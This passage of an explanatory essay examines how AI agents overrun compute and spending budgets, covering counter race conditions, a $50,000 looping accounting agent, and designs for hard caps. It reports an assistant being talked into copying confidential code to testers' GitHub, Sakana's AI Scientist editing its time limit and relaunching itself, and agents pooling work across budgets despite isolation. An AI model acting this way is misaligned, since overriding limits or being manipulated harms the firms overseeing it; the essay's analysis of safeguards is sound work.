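Khan then added a lock, which lets only one sub-agent use the counter at a time, and made each sub-agent reserve an estimated 31 before calling the model. The first reservation left 29, so the program refused the other two calls. None of the 30 runs exceeded the budget. But two calls would have used only 46, so the program also refused a call that the budget could have covered.

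Splitting the budget in advance had a similar drawback. Each of the three sub-agents got a share of 20, less than the estimate of 31, so none started. With a budget of 100, each got 33 and all three finished, using 69 in total.

Khan had turned off almost all of the model's randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical. They show how the fault works but not how common it is. The model's judgement played no part in either result, and even sub-agents that cared deeply about their employer's money would have overspent in the same way. Khan's remedy is a budget tool in the programming language Rust, which rejects the faulty program before it can run. A correctly locked counter in Python, the language of most agent frameworks, works just as well, but the programmer has to remember to add the lock.

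### Counting the wrong thing, or counting too late

Developers often use a cap on steps as if it were a cap on money. Khan tested five existing set-ups on a task prone to repeated retries, with a budget of two cents. Three limited only the number of steps, to 20, 5 and 4. The other two tracked money but checked the total after each call, when the provider had already charged for it. All five overspent in every one of 30 runs. In a similar test with other models and a budget of about half a cent, the overshoot reached 1,395% of the cap.

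A cap on steps limits spending only if each step has a maximum price, and the price tends to rise during a run because the model rereads a longer record each time. SC Media quotes an example from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, in which the first turn costs a tenth of a cent and the hundredth costs about 50 cents. If the price rose steadily, the whole session would cost about $25, even though no single turn cost more than about 50 cents.

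Khan's tool avoids overspending by reserving a pessimistic estimate before each call and returning the unused part afterwards. In a trial on a real agent framework with a cap of five cents, it served 22 of 40 tasks for 4.04 cents. It refused the other 18 because it was reserving about 1.04 cents per task and only 0.96 cents remained. The tasks it served had cost about 0.18 cents each on average, so it was reserving between five and six times the real cost.

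Reasoning models make the estimate less reliable. Khan's guarantee depends on the provider not charging for more output than the caller allows, but some providers bill for hidden reasoning that this limit doesn't cover. For such models, Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning limits first and the tool as a backup.

### The accounting agent

Mandiant, Google's security firm, reported a much larger bill. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got into a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted business transactions in progress.

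*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) adds that a financial services company was using the agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking for help.

The averages are more than four calls a second and about $3.30 a call. At Claude Fable 5's price and speed, $3.30 pays for roughly 66,000 output tokens, which would take 17 minutes to produce. Either many calls ran at once or most of the money went on long inputs, other paid services or something else besides output. The published accounts don't show which.

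Help Net Security also doesn't say whether the company had set a spending cap. It presents the case as an example of weak controls. Churchill, whose firm runs its own agents, argues that the missing control was a cap that stops the agent before its next paid call. That seems likely, since a working cap of $500 would have stopped the loop after about 150 calls, or just over half a minute.

A spending ceiling would have done less to prevent the disrupted transactions. Churchill reports that the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, where a wrong entry might cost almost nothing. He suggests letting such an agent propose corrections while a person or a separate check applies them. This would limit the agent's scope by restricting which actions it can complete alone.

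Permissions can fail too. In another case from the Mandiant report, testers persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant copied confidential code to a GitHub account that the testers controlled. Its permissions allowed this because the company had approved GitHub as a destination. Whoever wrote that rule was presumably thinking of the company's own accounts. A firm that lets its cloud agent move backups to cheaper storage could make the same mistake.

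### Were the limits missing or did they fail?

OWASP calls the general problem "unbounded consumption", meaning that an application lacks proper controls on its use of resources. It ranked this risk tenth in its 2025 list for language-model applications and sixth in its 2026 list, according to SC Media. The higher rank reflects greater concern as agents become more complex, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

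The security company Forcepoint simulated one such case, in which a research agent reads a source that keeps suggesting further topics. Without a proper budget, the agent made 500 calls at an assumed price of two cents each, or $10 in total. With a limit on calls, a limit on how long a chain of searches could get, and an automatic cutoff, it made one call. The 500 figure means little by itself, because Forcepoint had set the demonstration to stop there. The company said it had not yet seen this exact attack in real use.

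Khan's catalogue includes cases where limits were missing and cases where they didn't work. Twelve entries concern frameworks with no dependable budget for a whole run. Another describes a framework with a token limiter that the software didn't apply on each pass through the agent's loop. The three sub-agents had a budget and a check, but exceeded the budget because the check came at the wrong moment. In the accounting case, there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether a cap was absent or faulty.

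These are faults in ordinary software and in how people configured it, and ordinary software can correct them. To that extent the records support the sceptic, since none of the repairs requires an agent with values. But the records also weaken the sceptic's first premise. Every agent in the catalogue ran on finite compute, and one user still lost $2,150. Finite compute becomes a useful bound only after someone sets a limit below what is available and builds a check that enforces it.

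Khan found no case in which a framework prevented an overrun before any user had paid. This is weaker evidence against the frameworks than it seems, because users have no surprise bill to report when a cap works.

### The AI Scientist and its time limit

The best-known report of an agent trying to change its own limit, a fault not found in the catalogue, dates from 2024. That year the Japanese company Sakana AI released a system that generated ideas for machine-learning studies, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), when some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Another time, it added a command that made the experiment relaunch itself, and copies multiplied until a person intervened. In one run it saved its progress so often that the files took up nearly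 a terabyte.

Sakana AI said the system modified and launched "its own execution script". The 2024 blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* treated the episode as an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek resources whatever the goal.

A commenter on the post then read the code that Sakana AI had released and concluded that the system seemed to have changed part of the experiment it was supposed to revise, rather than the program that ran it. The system's job was to revise a file called experiment.py, which contained the experiment. A separate program ran that file and, in the released version, enforced the time limit. The system could not edit that program. Sakana AI's screenshot of the change shows a timer that uses a variable name from the released versions of experiment.py and looks nothing like the timer in the separate program. Nothing in the released instructions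 told the system to leave the experiment's timer alone.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, describes the same arrangement, in which a coding assistant revises experiment.py up to five times for each idea. The commenter's reading is still an inference, because the screenshot doesn't match any of the released logs and probably shows an earlier version of the code, whose instructions may have differed. But that reading fits the evidence better than the original description. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) repeats the original description and adds that the edit raised the limit from two hours to four.

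The self-launching experiment has a similar explanation. The instructions included the phrase "we will run the command", followed by the command itself. The model appears to have misread this as meaning that its code should run the command, when it meant that other software would.

Another commenter compared the system to a junior engineer who lengthens a time limit to make a failing test pass, without understanding what the test is for. If that comparison is right, the episode is weak evidence of a drive for resources. The commenter added that the motive may not matter much, because an agent that misunderstands a barrier can remove it as effectively as one that resents it.

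Whichever reading is right, a time limit inside a file that the agent edits is not a hard cap. Even a secure two-hour limit on each copy of the experiment would not have restricted the number of copies.

Later research systems put their time limits elsewhere. *CodeScientist* (2025) runs each experiment in a container, a sealed-off environment that ends the experiment after a set time, 7,200 seconds in one example. The model's instructions also state the limit and recommend using less data if the experiment is too slow, which removes the ambiguity in Sakana AI's instructions. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), the agent chooses its own time limit, up to a fixed ceiling.

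*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a system that goes further than Sakana AI's because it is supposed to rewrite its own scaffold. A protected core holds the spending limits and rejects any revision that changes even one byte of the core's files. Once an agent's run reaches its cap, one limit ends the run at the next model call. Another covers the whole session and prevents new agents from starting. The agents can therefore change almost everything about how they work except the rules for stopping them. As with Anthropic's session budgets, the last call can still overshoot the cap.

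### Budgets for runs and budgets for tasks

Even a secure compute cap on each run can leave total compute uncapped. METR and OpenAI have both reported that in July 2026, agents with separate budgets pooled their work so that projects outlasted single runs, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents.

The same arithmetic applies to more ordinary work. If the firm runs its cloud agent every night with a cap of two million tokens, and each run can read the previous night's notes, the project has 60 million tokens over 30 nights. At $50 per million, that is $3,000, compared with $100 for a single night. The firm may be happy to pay, but the nightly cap no longer reflects how much it is willing to spend on the project.

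One way to close the gap is to attach the budget to the task. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which trusted software divides a job into subtasks before the agent starts and gives each subtask a single token allowance. The agent can change its plan within a subtask, but it can't create new subtasks with fresh allowances, and retrying doesn't renew the old one. Recovery from errors draws on a separate allowance, which the agent can't refill either. Every model call counts, including those that manage or repair the process.

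Chen, Lyu and colleagues designed this system to stop attackers from wasting a company's tokens, but it would also have suited the accounting agent, whose costs came from repeated attempts at one correction. The guarantee holds only if all requests pass through the trusted software. They exclude effects that the software can't observe, and their main budget counts only tokens, so it would have to be extended to cover the 200 rented machines.

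### How budgets grow

People also change budgets deliberately, usually upwards. The AI Scientist produced a paper for less than $15 in 2024, according to the abstract quoted in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, enough for 160 such papers. The comparison is loose because the $2,400 covers everything a researcher does with AI, while the $15 covers a single paper. OpenAI also makes the models, so other firms probably spend much less.

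Token prices have both fallen and risen. OpenAI charged $60 per million written tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in 2023. Khan gives a price of $10 for the later GPT-4o, while the more capable Claude Fable 5 costs $50. A $100 cap would therefore allow about 1.7 million tokens from GPT-4, 10 million from GPT-4o and 2 million from Fable 5. A firm that sets its cap in dollars and then changes models may allow several times as much reasoning without deciding to.

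Context windows have grown much faster. GPT-4 originally handled about 8,000 tokens. A model writing 65 tokens a second would fill that window in about two minutes, but would take more than four hours to fill a million-token window. An engineer who relied on the context window to end runs in 2023 would have lost that tight limit by upgrading to a model with a much larger window.

Budgets have risen largely because longer work now pays off more often. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of the research tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Suppose an attempt at such a task costs $100 in tokens, a finished task saves $300 of a researcher's time, and a failed one does no other harm. In March an attempt would have been worth 0.23 × $300 = $69 on average, less than its cost. By October it would have been worth $138,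 so a manager who refused the expense in March would have had good reason to approve it in October.

Success rates varied widely around the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. On the same assumptions, the first kind of task would justify spending up to $237 an attempt and the second only $75. A single spending cap would therefore be too low for the monitoring tasks, too high for the coding tasks, or both.

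A cap thus reflects somebody's judgement of what further reasoning is worth at current prices and success rates, and the firm moves the cap whenever that judgement changes. The pressure to raise it can be strongest when a run has just reached it, because the firm has already spent $100 on an unfinished job and the agent may report that it needs only a little more. That report may be too optimistic. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, models that misjudged how much work remained usually underestimated it.

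If the firm finds that longer runs save more money, it might raise the agent's allowance from two million tokens to ten million because it judges the extra savings to be worth up to $400 more a night. That decision would be only about money, but the larger allowance would also give the agent more room to work out indirect ways of getting rid of the backups.
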